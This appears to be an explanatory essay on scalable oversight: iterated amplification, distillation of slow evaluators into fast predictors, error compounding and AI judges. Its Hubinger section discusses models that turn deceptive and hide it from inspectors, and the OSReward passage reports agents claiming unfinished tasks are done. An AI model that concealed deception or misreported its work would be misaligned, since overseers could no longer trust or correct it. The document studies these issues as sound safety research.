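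People often accept a decision they dislike because they had a say in it, and even a correct forecast of what they would have said doesn't give them one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that AI labs have defined democracy in terms of deliberation and random selection, which leaves out much of what a healthy democracy involves. Even a perfect simulation of a citizen panel would leave out the same things.

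The panels' judgments can also be disputed. Hewitt and colleagues point out that experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that no such choice is free of bias. A model trained on a poll with a slanted briefing would carry the slant beyond that poll into every question it answered. In Leike's version, participants also use AI assistants, and about 44% of the people in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment said that a ten-minute conversation with an AI model had changed their views. The model would then learn opinions that another model had helped to form.

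A more modest use of language models is to help people deliberate. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) found in pilot experiments that Anthropic's Claude made conversations on Polis, a platform for large public consultations, more efficient to run. This lowers the cost of each human deliberation, so a fixed budget could pay for more of the panels needed to train and check a predictor.

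## The distillation step in iterated amplification

In the schemes described so far, the overseer does the slow thinking and the predictor copies the result. Iterated amplification also has the predictor assist the overseer. As the predictor improves, the overseer can use it on harder cases and give better answers, which the predictor then learns to copy.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested this loop on small problems. They call the human expert H and the model X. H receives a question that is hard to answer alone, thinks of an easier question whose answer would help, and puts it to X. After a fixed number of these subquestions, H combines X's answers into a final one. The paper's name for H working with several copies of X is

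$$\text{Amplify}^{H}(X)$$

X trains to predict the final answers of this combination, just as it would ordinarily train on answers from H alone. H then consults the improved X.

X begins by answering at random, so at first H with X's help is only as good as H alone. But H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns the answers to the harder questions too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H. With three subquestions per question, ten levels of splitting would take 59,049 copies at the lowest level alone. X gives the final answer directly instead of following the team's procedure, and may reach it in a completely different way.

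An overseer who rated lectures this way might ask X for a lecture's ten main claims, ask whether the cited source supports each one, and spend five minutes weighing the answers instead of two hours on the lecture. The judgment's depth comes from consulting many copies of X, so nobody has to think about one lecture for very long.

The loop resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to find a better one than its network would pick without searching, and the network then learns to imitate the search. But the rules of the game determine who won, which gives AlphaZero an outside measure of success that iterated amplification lacks. In Christiano and colleagues' example of choosing between two designs for a transit system, the subquestions concern cost, usefulness and risk. Combining the answers means deciding which risks are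 acceptable and how to compare benefits to different people. X has to learn those values from the way H combines the answers.

### Two savings in human effort

H would still have to take part in every training example, and X needs millions of them. A second model, the human predictor H', therefore learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and turns the subanswers into a final answer. Training runs four processes at the same time.

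1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, while the computer records every subquestion and final answer.
2. H' trains on these records to predict what H will ask or answer next.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from process 3.

Iterated amplification amortizes human judgment twice. H' learns from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, and replaces H across millions of training examples. X then learns to answer in one step questions that would otherwise take between 3 and 10 calls to H' and X.

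H' should need fewer examples than a model that learns to solve whole problems, because it only has to learn how to split a question and combine the subanswers. But H has to keep supplying examples throughout training, because X's subanswers change as it improves, and the older records don't cover the new situations that result. The lecture system needs new evaluations every day for a similar reason.

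### Applying a permutation many times

A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items. Suppose a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 back to 1. The task is to find σᵏ(x), the number reached by applying σ to x *k* times. H can look up a single application without error.

H's method is to halve the number of applications:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma\big(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))\big)$$

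To find σ⁵(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 7, then asks for σ²(7) and gets 8. One lookup of σ(8) gives the answer, 5.

X can answer the two subquestions because it has already learned to apply σ twice by copying H, who can do it with two lookups. Once X can handle up to 3 applications, H can use it to handle up to 7, and repeating the process extends this to 15, 31 and 63. For 63 applications, H asks X two questions about 31 applications each and looks up one more step. Without a trained X, the method would have to break the problem down into 63 separate lookups, so as an ordinary algorithm it saves no lookups. After training, X answers in one step.

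The permutations grew from 8 elements to 64 during training. The size increased whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

### Results and the missing human

Christiano and colleagues compared the loop with ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, using five tasks.

| Task | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
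| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after up to 63 applications | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The loop solved all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. If each call took a person five minutes, 7,000 calls would take 583 hours, or about three days of the 200-hour daily budget in the running example. At the same pace and budget, ten million answers would take more than 11 years.

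But no person took part in the experiments, where H was a short algorithm that applied rules like the halving rule above. The paper acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether people can break interesting real problems into parts, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it. It says realistic tasks will probably need many more examples. An overseer would split a lecture on medieval trade differently from one on statistics, whereas the halving rule never changes.

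The tasks were also easier in two other ways. The simplest questions always got a correct answer, so errors could arise only on more complex questions. The researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was reasonably likely to be among them. To do the same, a developer who wanted X to judge lectures would have to predict what an overseer might ask about them.

The loop also needs H with copies of X to do better than X alone, even if only slightly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Human participants answered exam questions and time-limited reading questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided.

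That result depends on what the person can add. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it. Training GPT-4 to imitate those physicians would probably have made it worse at diagnosis. Once X outperforms the person who consults it, a round of the loop can lower its accuracy unless the person mostly organizes the copies' work and leaves the answers to them.

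### How errors travel

The distilled model is usually slightly less accurate than the system it imitates, and the next system to be imitated is built from that model. In the permutation task, the distilled model X was always less accurate than the combination it imitated. The combination was slightly less accurate at each difficulty level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers.

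If each of *k* subanswers is right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and the final answer needs every subanswer, then the final answer is right with probability

$$p^{k}$$

If ten subanswers are each 95% reliable, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When the answers from one level become the subanswers for the next, the loss of reliability compounds. The table assumes ten subquestions per question, an H who never makes a mistake, and an X that copies perfectly.

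| Reliability of the simplest answers | One level up | Two levels up | Three levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra level multiplies the error rate by about ten, as long as the rate is small. Imperfect copying adds further errors. In the permutation task, reaching 63 applications takes five levels with two subquestions each. If X copied its target correctly 99% of the time at each level, its accuracy would fall from 99% on the easiest questions to 97%, 93%, 86% and 73% at successive levels.

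The loop worked in 2018 because X kept training on all levels at once. Accuracy on squaring and cubing permutations soon reached nearly 100%, which improved the subanswers used one level up, and so on up the levels. Errors of this kind are temporary, since more training at the bottom removes them from the levels above. H' also consulted a running average of recent versions of X, so one bad training step had little effect on the next answers.

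An error does less damage when the final answer is an average than when it depends on every step. If an overseer rates a lecture by the share of ten claims that hold up, and X misjudges each claim 5% of the time, X gets half a claim wrong on average, so the rating is usually off by no more than 0.1. If the overseer instead asks whether the lecture's argument holds, and the argument is a chain of ten steps, there is a 40% chance that X misjudges at least one step at the same error rate.

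H can also catch some errors. In the shortest-path task, X proposes the next point on a route, and H tests whether the point is connected to the start. H may also ask for a second proposal and keep the better one. For many questions, H has no such test. Someone checking a lecture can see that X cited a source that doesn't exist, but not that X misread a real one. The errors H misses are therefore mostly plausible ones, and X learns them as correct answers.

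### Voting and its limits

Asking several copies the same subquestion and taking the majority answer can stop errors from growing. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority of three copies is then wrong about 3ε² of the time. With *k* subquestions per question, the error rate one level up is about 3*k*ε², which is lower than ε only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{3k}$$

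With ten subquestions, the threshold is about 3.3%. A 1% error rate falls to 0.3% one level up, while a 5% error rate rises to 7%.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on errors over many rounds. The researchers trained small models on correct answers to easy problems. In each later round, a model labeled slightly harder problems and trained on its own labels. Nobody broke the problems into parts, but each round's labels came from the previous round's model, as in iterated amplification.

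When the digits were written in reverse order, a model that had seen correct sums of up to 16 digits learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. With the digits in the usual order, the same procedure failed after a few rounds because wrong labels made the next model worse, which made the next labels worse still. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. The wrong answers were often too short, and a simple filter that removed short answers kept the model above 98% accuracy on numbers of up to 70 digits through 60 rounds.

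Voting improved accuracy on multiplication. Lee and colleagues gave the same problems to five models trained from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. On products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, while the answers they kept were 93.3% correct. However, voting discards every problem on which fewer than four models agree, and these are probably the harder ones.

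Lee and colleagues also added wrong labels on purpose. The models tolerated errors up to a point, after which their accuracy dropped sharply, and they could tolerate more in round 20 than in round 5. Small, realistic mistakes, such as a final digit that was off by one or missing, did more damage than random numbers. With further rounds, the models also became less likely to correctly solve problems they had mislabeled earlier.

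Voting helps only when copies make different mistakes. If each copy gets 1% of subquestions wrong and every copy shares half of those errors, a vote among three copies will still get the shared half wrong, and a question that depends on ten subquestions will have an error rate of about 5%. *Universality and security amplification* makes the same distinction for bad behavior. If a trustworthy agent misbehaves by chance on one day in a million, two copies in a group will almost never misbehave at once, but some situations may cause all the copies to misbehave together. Using different models may help less as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

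Voting also assumes that correct answers match. Two careful overseers can write good evaluations of a lecture that share almost no sentences, so someone would have to decide which differences matter before counting votes.

### Oversight by the amplified overseer

Voting among copies won't correct a mistake they all share or catch a model that has learned to look good while pursuing something else. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a variant of the loop that adds inspections. Whenever the training target changes, a human with access to an earlier version of X inspects the new X for deceptive or catastrophic behavior. The human uses transparency tools, which partly reveal what a model computes internally, and searches for inputs that make the new X misbehave. The new X becomes the next assistant only if it passes.

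The inspector is at least as capable as anything X has learned to imitate, because X was trained to copy a human with this same assistance. The inspection also takes human time only once per round, no matter how many questions X later answers, so an overseer could spend weeks on it.

Hubinger lists several ways in which it could fail. X may become stronger than the combination it copied, for example by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and it must do this to some extent to be useful. Even a stronger inspector might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Inspections must also be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, because a model that is already deceptive may start to hide it. Inspectors could instead check for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as choosing answers by how well they match the target, regardless of their consequences.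 Training might also produce models that nobody can understand well enough to approve, so that every inspection fails.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a rough idea of how well a chain of overseers can supervise a much stronger system. It models a series of steps in which weaker, trusted systems oversee stronger ones, and calculates the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. In its numerical examples, the chain succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer, and less often for larger gaps. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91% of the points.

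Hubinger also mentions a version of the loop that uses less human labor, in which X sometimes takes the human's place, more often when it is confident. This has the same weakness as sampling only the doubtful cases, and X also trains on its own confident mistakes.

### The case that the loop will stall

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubts that a team of people who each think briefly can do the work of someone who thinks for years. Training needs many labels, so each simulated person can work for perhaps a day. If each label took a month of work (160 hours), the 200 hours a day in the running example would produce about one label a day.

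He imagines agents who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asks how a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a neural network training method that takes calculus to understand. Either some member of the team comes to understand the method, which takes longer than a day, or the members follow steps that none of them understands, like clerks carrying out a computer program by hand. In the second case, the members' good intentions would not make the result good, because none of them would know what the whole procedure was doing.

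Christiano, whose replies appear in the same post, doesn't assume that good parts make a good whole. He expects trouble from specific kinds of optimization, and wants to start with weak agents that avoid these kinds and combine the agents in ways that don't introduce them. He accepts that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but believes that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. Whether they would depends on how much of thinking can be split into short pieces, which he suggested testing with experiments. In *Prize for probable problems*, which asks for arguments against his approach, he lists parts of cognition that may be too big for amplification among the obstacles that might make the approach fail.

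Yudkowsky also points out that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had an outside score to learn from. If a Go network plays better when it runs longer, but only up to a limit, a copy trained on its long runs could play as well as the network does at that limit. Further rounds would add nothing, because the training loop would contain no evidence that better moves exist. An overseer's judgment may have a similar limit, as people's slow verdicts on political statements did in the 2018 prediction experiment.

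Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on more than this suggests. Yudkowsky thinks a perfect imitation of a good person would be safe, but that building one may take a system more capable than the person, just as it is harder to imitate a Go master exactly than to beat him. He worries that the safety would disappear quickly once the imitation was imperfect. Christiano doesn't expect perfect imitation either. He wants imitations that make many mistakes but don't pursue harmful aims, and he relies on a smarter overseer to check for those aims. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him such oversight was impossible. He also thinks a system ten times as slow as its competitors would almost certainly fail, so the loop has little room for extra votes and inspections.

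A model can learn to imitate a person as they are today, or as they are after a month of studying category theory. But Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a model whose weights no longer change can't imitate the studying itself, at least not well enough to cover years spent building a new field. His example is a language model trained on data without linear algebra and then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not go on to make progress in the subject, because each concept depends on earlier ones that the model never absorbed into its weights.

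Commenters replied that a model can write notes and explanations for itself that later steps can build on. One described new methods that turn a document into weight changes almost immediately. Byrnes answered that notes are only more text to a model that doesn't understand the subject.

Byrnes's argument applies more to a single round than to the whole loop, because X's weights change between rounds. If H and X worked out the basics of matrices in one round, distillation could let X use them fluently in the next. Byrnes allows that a training program that keeps gathering new data and updating the weights might learn this way, although he wouldn't call that imitation. The main question is then whether H and a fixed X can get far enough in a single round to reach a new idea.

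AI systems have become far more capable since 2018, mostly through pretraining and reinforcement learning. That progress provides little evidence about whether splitting questions among copies of a human would have worked.

### Language models since 2025

Several recent projects with language models use the loop or its name, usually without the human. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, built from existing Llama and Qwen models and trained by "iterated distillation and amplification." In the amplification step, a model uses extra computation to find a better answer, for instance by reasoning at length, sampling several answers or checking them. In the distillation step, it learns to give the better answer directly. After about 75 days of development by a small team, the 70-billion-parameter version beat Llama 3.3, a model of the same size,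 and the larger Llama 4 Scout on most standard benchmarks. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* reports that the company then applied the method to a 671-billion-parameter model, which did better than DeepSeek R1 on reasoning tasks in the company's internal tests.

Deep Cogito presents the method as an alignment strategy whose results aren't limited by an overseer's intelligence. But the 2018 loop included a person because that person's choices set the standard for a good answer. A model that thinks longer about whether a lecture deserves an hour of a student's time produces its own more considered opinion, and nothing in Deep Cogito's loop connects that opinion to what the overseer would conclude. Deep Cogito uses the method in all domains, though this problem matters less in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test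 can supply the standard.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) also describes its training as distillation and amplification, but the model learns from a stronger outside model, and no overseer gets stronger during training. The larger model, DeepSeek, produced 5 million examples of multi-step computer tasks. In a later stage, a teacher model criticized the smaller model's failed attempts so that it could learn from the corrected ones.

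*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the original idea, since each generation learns from the one before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted planning problems, and the researchers trained the next generation only on the successful attempts. Within five generations, the model more than doubled its score on every kind of problem tested and found much longer plans than the original model could.

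The researchers could discard failed plans because anyone can check whether a plan works. The paper warns about the case where nobody checks and users' reactions decide which outputs go into the next round of training. Each generation would then learn from whatever people had liked, in effect training on a reward that no one chose and that developers may find hard to control. The lecture system would be trained on clicks and quick ratings, and each generation's errors would be passed on to the next.

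## What a fast model loses when it copies a slow evaluator

Iterated amplification compounds whatever each round of copying loses, but a scheme with a single round also depends on how good the copy is. Retained gain puts a number on this. If *A* is accuracy, the share of decisions an evaluator gets right, then

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{A_{\text{predictor}} - A_{\text{shallow}}}{A_{\text{deep}} - A_{\text{shallow}}}$$

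Suppose overseers judging lectures are right 60% of the time after 30 seconds and 85% after two hours. A predictor that learned from the two-hour verdicts and is right 75% of the time keeps 15 of those 25 percentage points, so its retained gain is 60%. The retained gain would be negative if the predictor did worse than the 30-second verdicts, and above 100% if it did better than the two-hour verdicts.

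The ratio means little when the deep evaluation is barely better than the shallow one. On the political statements in the 2018 prediction experiment, several minutes of research hardly improved people's scores, so a predictor had almost no improvement to keep. If the deep evaluation leads by 4 points and a test measures each accuracy only to within 2 points, a predictor that keeps half of the lead could appear to keep twice the lead, or to score below the shallow evaluation.

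The result also depends on the shallow baseline, because a model trained on thousands of 30-second verdicts may be more accurate than a single verdict. If such a model were right 70% of the time in the example, the two-hour labels would have added only 5 of a possible 15 percentage points, or 33%. A developer can use this stricter comparison to judge whether the longer evaluations were worth paying for.

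### Where the accuracy goes

A predictor can fall short because it never sees the facts that decided the verdict. An overseer who spends two hours on a lecture may find a survey that contradicts the lecturer's claim. If the predictor gets only the transcript and didn't see the survey in training, it can learn at most that lecturers often misquote their sources in lectures of this kind, however many labels it trains on.

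*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing in browsers, on phones and in desktop programs. A judge normally saw the last five screenshots of a run and a text record of the agent's actions and stated reasoning. When the researchers removed the text and retested twelve of the judges, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed.

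A predictor can also have all the facts it needs but too little computation to use them. A language model's immediate answer comes from one pass through its layers, which is a fixed amount of computation. When the model writes out its reasoning, it makes another pass for every token (a word or part of a word), and later steps can build on earlier ones. A slow evaluation may take more steps than a single pass can perform.

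Or the predictor may have too few examples. With 100 labels a day, it may need years to learn what the overseers are looking for, even if the transcript contains everything that matters and one pass is enough to process it.

A developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time on cases that overseers have already judged. Adding the overseer's notes to the predictor's input shows how much accuracy the predictor loses because it lacks facts the overseer had. Letting the predictor reason at length shows how much it loses by answering quickly. Comparing training on half of the labels with training on all of them shows whether accuracy is still rising with more labels.

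### Fast and slow modes of the same model

The gap between shallow and deep evaluation is easy to measure in AI judges because one model can answer both ways. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 comparisons between two answers. The model gives its choice, A or B, as its first token in fast mode and writes out its reasoning before choosing in slow mode. A fast verdict took 0.12 seconds and a slow one 27 seconds.

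They tested both modes on three benchmarks. RewardBench is the most widely used test of reward models, RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions with objective answers.

| Benchmark | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Only slow mode right | Only fast mode right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
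| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 25.7% | 18.1% | 9.7% |

On RewardBench, the slow, thinking mode fixed 671 of the fast mode's mistakes and made 402 new ones. The fast mode got some of those 402 right by luck, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the slow mode also overthinks some easy cases.

In a further test, the model reasoned at length only when its fast answer was uncertain. This matched the slow mode's average accuracy across the three benchmarks (84.3% against 84.2%) with 22.5% fewer tokens. The fast answer was final in 39% of comparisons, and about 4% of those answers were wrong. Like uncertainty sampling, this method does not catch confident mistakes.

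The gap between the two modes is what a distillation would have to close, but neither mode was trained to copy the other. Wu and colleagues trained the fast mode first, on the correct choices, and then the slow mode. Training the slow mode left the fast mode's RewardBench score almost unchanged, at 87.5% instead of 87.8%.

Results from another fast model, Skywork-Reward-V2, suggest how much of the gap comes from a shortage of examples. This model also builds on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but it learned from about 20 million comparisons, a thousand times as many. It beat the slow mode on RewardBench, with 93.7%, and on JudgeBench, with 73.4%. On RM-Bench it scored 82.6%, so the extra labels closed only 2.3 points of the 7.9-point gap.

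RM-Bench is probably a better guide than RewardBench to what a fast model loses. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box and the rejected answer doesn't, so a fast model can score well by learning the formatting.

How much thinking helps varies a lot by task. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three smaller Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. These are the results for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters.

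| Task | Immediate verdict | After reasoning | Immediate verdict with a written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Models used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation with reasoning as without it. Wu and colleagues measured a much larger difference in time, 230-fold, probably because a model reads its input all at once but writes its reasoning one token at a time. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 44.5% on hard chat without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both worse than guessing.

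The safety row may be the most useful one for an overseer. The rubric there is a list of criteria, such as what a proper refusal contains, written once and attached to every case. Adding it raised accuracy by 11 points for about a quarter more computation, while reasoning raised accuracy by 3.5 points. When an evaluation mostly means applying a policy, overseers can do much of the careful thinking in advance and give the result to a fast model as text.

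Sun and colleagues found that longer thinking helped weak judges most. It added 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest judge in that test, and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Qwen went from no thinking to some, while Opus went from a very high setting to the maximum. Even so, the strongest judges had little left to gain from more thinking about the same evidence.

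### Copying the answers without the reasoning

A direct test of distillation takes the answers that a model reached slowly and trains a fast model to give them at once. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, did this with Llama-2-70B-chat, a model that is now far out of date. The title uses psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking. Their procedure had three steps:

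1. The model answers many questions by a slow method, usually several times each.
2. A filter keeps the answers that are consistent, for example by majority vote.
3. The same model trains to produce the final answer directly from the question, without the reasoning.

In one task, the model read a story about who had flipped a coin, then had to say whether the coin was still heads up. The slow method first rephrased the question. In another task, the model joined the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb."

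| Task | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Fast accuracy after training | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93% |
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 469% |

The retained gain on the coin-flip task is about 85% when the baseline is an untrained fast model with a sentence or two added to its prompt, such as "Flip means reverse." The added text raised the untrained model to 66.8%. Measured against the untrained model without that text, the copying looks nearly perfect.

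Yu and colleagues also distilled a slow judge, which is closer to the overseer's case. Given a question and two answers, the judge listed the criteria that mattered, scored the answers on each one and averaged the scores. This took five to six times as much compute as an ordinary verdict. The researchers ran it on 19,672 pairs of answers, each in both orders, and discarded the pairs where swapping the order changed the winner. The fast judge trained on the remaining pairs wrote only four tokens, and on two benchmarks it agreed with people more often than the slow judge did.

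The same procedure failed on grade-school mathematics. The model trained on 7,461 problems with answers it had reached by writing out its steps, and still performed poorly when it had to answer at once. Only 56.8% of the majority-vote answers were right, but the last-letters teacher was even less accurate, so wrong labels alone don't explain the failure. A word problem probably takes more steps than the model could learn to do in one pass from just the answers.

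### Why a copy can beat its teacher

Letter-joining worked so well because the correct answers all follow one simple rule. A model that trains on both correct and wrong answers can learn that rule, but it can't find any pattern in the errors. Even without the majority-vote filter, the trained model got 87.5%.

When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own filtered fast answers, it reached 69.5%, already better than the slow method, so part of the improvement did not come from slow thinking. The high retained gain therefore mostly reflects a teacher that could nearly do the task but made avoidable mistakes.

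Overseers also make careless mistakes. In another invented example, each two-hour verdict is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. A predictor that recognizes that a new lecture resembles five that overseers have already judged, and gives the majority verdict on those five, is right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a fresh two-hour evaluation.

As with voting among copies of a model, a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the voters share. Suppose instead that half of the errors are shared, because a confident speaker fools everyone on 10% of lectures. The majority of five is then right about 89% of the time, and more labels can't raise that above 90%.

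Without an answer key, a predictor that is more accurate than the overseers it learned from looks less accurate than they are. In the first version of the example, the predictor that is right 94% of the time would agree with a new two-hour verdict in only 77% of cases, because the verdict itself is often wrong. A second overseer would agree with that verdict in 68% of cases. A developer should therefore compare the predictor's agreement with overseers to the overseers' agreement with one another, as *GDPval* did. A predictor that agrees with overseers more than they agree with one another has probably averaged out some of their noise.

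AI judges' random errors seem to be a smaller problem than their systematic ones. When Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same input, 6–9% of its verdicts changed, but its overall accuracy stayed about the same. The judges also tended to misjudge the same agent runs. In about two-thirds of all errors, a judge accepted an incomplete task as finished, often because the agent had said it was done. A majority vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point. A predictor that learned from such judges would lose their random errors but keep their leniency.

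### Removing the steps gradually

Later work found that how a model learns to skip its reasoning matters a great deal. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) a list of up to 25 numbers. The models had to find the remainder when the sum was divided by a fixed number such as 7.

The model failed when trained on the lists and final answers alone, but succeeded when every intermediate remainder was written out. The researchers then kept training the successful model while removing the written remainders from its examples a few at a time. By the end, it gave the final answer immediately, often with perfect accuracy. It had only four layers, so it couldn't have done the 25 steps one after another.

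But when Tsilivis and colleagues skewed the totals by drawing the numbers differently, models that had learned to skip steps failed much more often, while models that wrote out every step did about as well as before. Accuracy on the skewed lists fell further with each step the researchers removed. The models had apparently found shortcuts that worked for the lists they trained on.

A predictor's retained gain could fall quickly when the system starts to produce new kinds of output. This is a reason to keep drawing training cases at random from the system's current decisions, so that the predictor is trained on the kinds of cases it will be used on.

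Learning to compute a remainder in one pass was harder for division by a prime number, such as 11 or 13, than for division by 14, 15 or 16. Division by 15 splits into separate calculations for 3 and 5, and Tsilivis and colleagues speculate that a calculation is easier to learn to do in one pass when its parts can run in parallel. If the same held for evaluations, ten independent checks on a lecture would survive distillation better than a ten-step argument in which each step depends on the previous one.

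Mathematical results on a simpler problem support the idea that the steps help even if the final model doesn't write them down. The task, called parity, is to say whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions of a string of bits is odd or even. Learning this from answers alone can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the string. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn it from polynomially many examples if training first includes the intermediate results and then removes them in stages. With *k* secret positions, this takes log₂ *k* stages, so 64 positions need six, and the finished model answers without writing any steps.

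*CausalFlip (2026)* compared the internal states of models answering questions about cause and effect. After training that hid the reasoning step by step, a model's internal state just before answering closely resembled that of a model that wrote its reasoning out. On one set of questions, the similarity was 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction, compared with 0.12 between the same model and one that had never trained on reasoning. This similarity makes it less likely that the model had merely memorized the answers, though it doesn't guarantee that the model reasons correctly.

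The oldest example of a fast model copying a slow evaluator comes from board games. Tsilivis and colleagues trace the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program and to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program. AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, trained its network to imitate its own search. Running the network without search shows how much it learned from the search.

The network alone played Go well, but much worse than the network with search, so the program kept searching in its matches. By the end of training, the network alone was far better than the searches it had copied in the early rounds. It never caught up with a search that used the latest network, because each improvement in the network also improved the search. Go also suits distillation unusually well, because everything that matters is on the board and a program can generate as many games as its developers' budget allows.

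### A small judge that learned from expensive ones

Sun and colleagues measured how long careful verdicts on computer-using agents take and how well a faster copy does. Three people independently labeled each of 1,019 runs, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. This work, including a further check of the hardest cases, took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run. At that rate, labeling the 70,000 runs in the training data would have taken people about 55,000 hours.

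Strong AI judges labeled the training data instead. Several of them judged each run, and the researchers kept only the roughly 85% of runs with nearly unanimous verdicts. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on these verdicts and one agreeing judge's explanation for each. A short round of reinforcement learning then concentrated on failed runs that looked like successes. The resulting model, OS-Shepherd-9B, still writes a brief explanation before its verdict, so the training distilled large models into a small one without removing the reasoning before the answer.

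The hard cases are 284 runs, most of which had divided the human annotators. About 70% of them are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would be right about 70% of the time. The table therefore gives balanced accuracy for these cases, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

| Judge | Cost of judging all 1,019 runs | Accuracy, all runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs | Hard failures caught |
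|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | $1.36 | 76.7% | 55.9% | 14.1% |

With Claude Opus 4.8 standing in for the deep evaluator and the untrained Qwen model for the shallow one, OS-Shepherd-9B retained 72% of the accuracy gain on all runs. For balanced accuracy, it retained 65% of the gain on all runs and 43% on the hard runs. The measure is only approximate here because the training labels came from a group of judges. The drop on hard runs makes sense because the filter had removed the runs on which strong judges disagreed, which most resemble the hard set.

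Sun and colleagues report that OS-Shepherd-9B beats every similarly priced judge on the hard runs. This holds for plain accuracy, but Gemini 3 Flash has higher balanced accuracy. The two judges make different kinds of mistakes. Gemini accepts most hard successes but also more than half of the hard failures. As with debate judges, false approvals are the more harmful error when the verdicts train another model.

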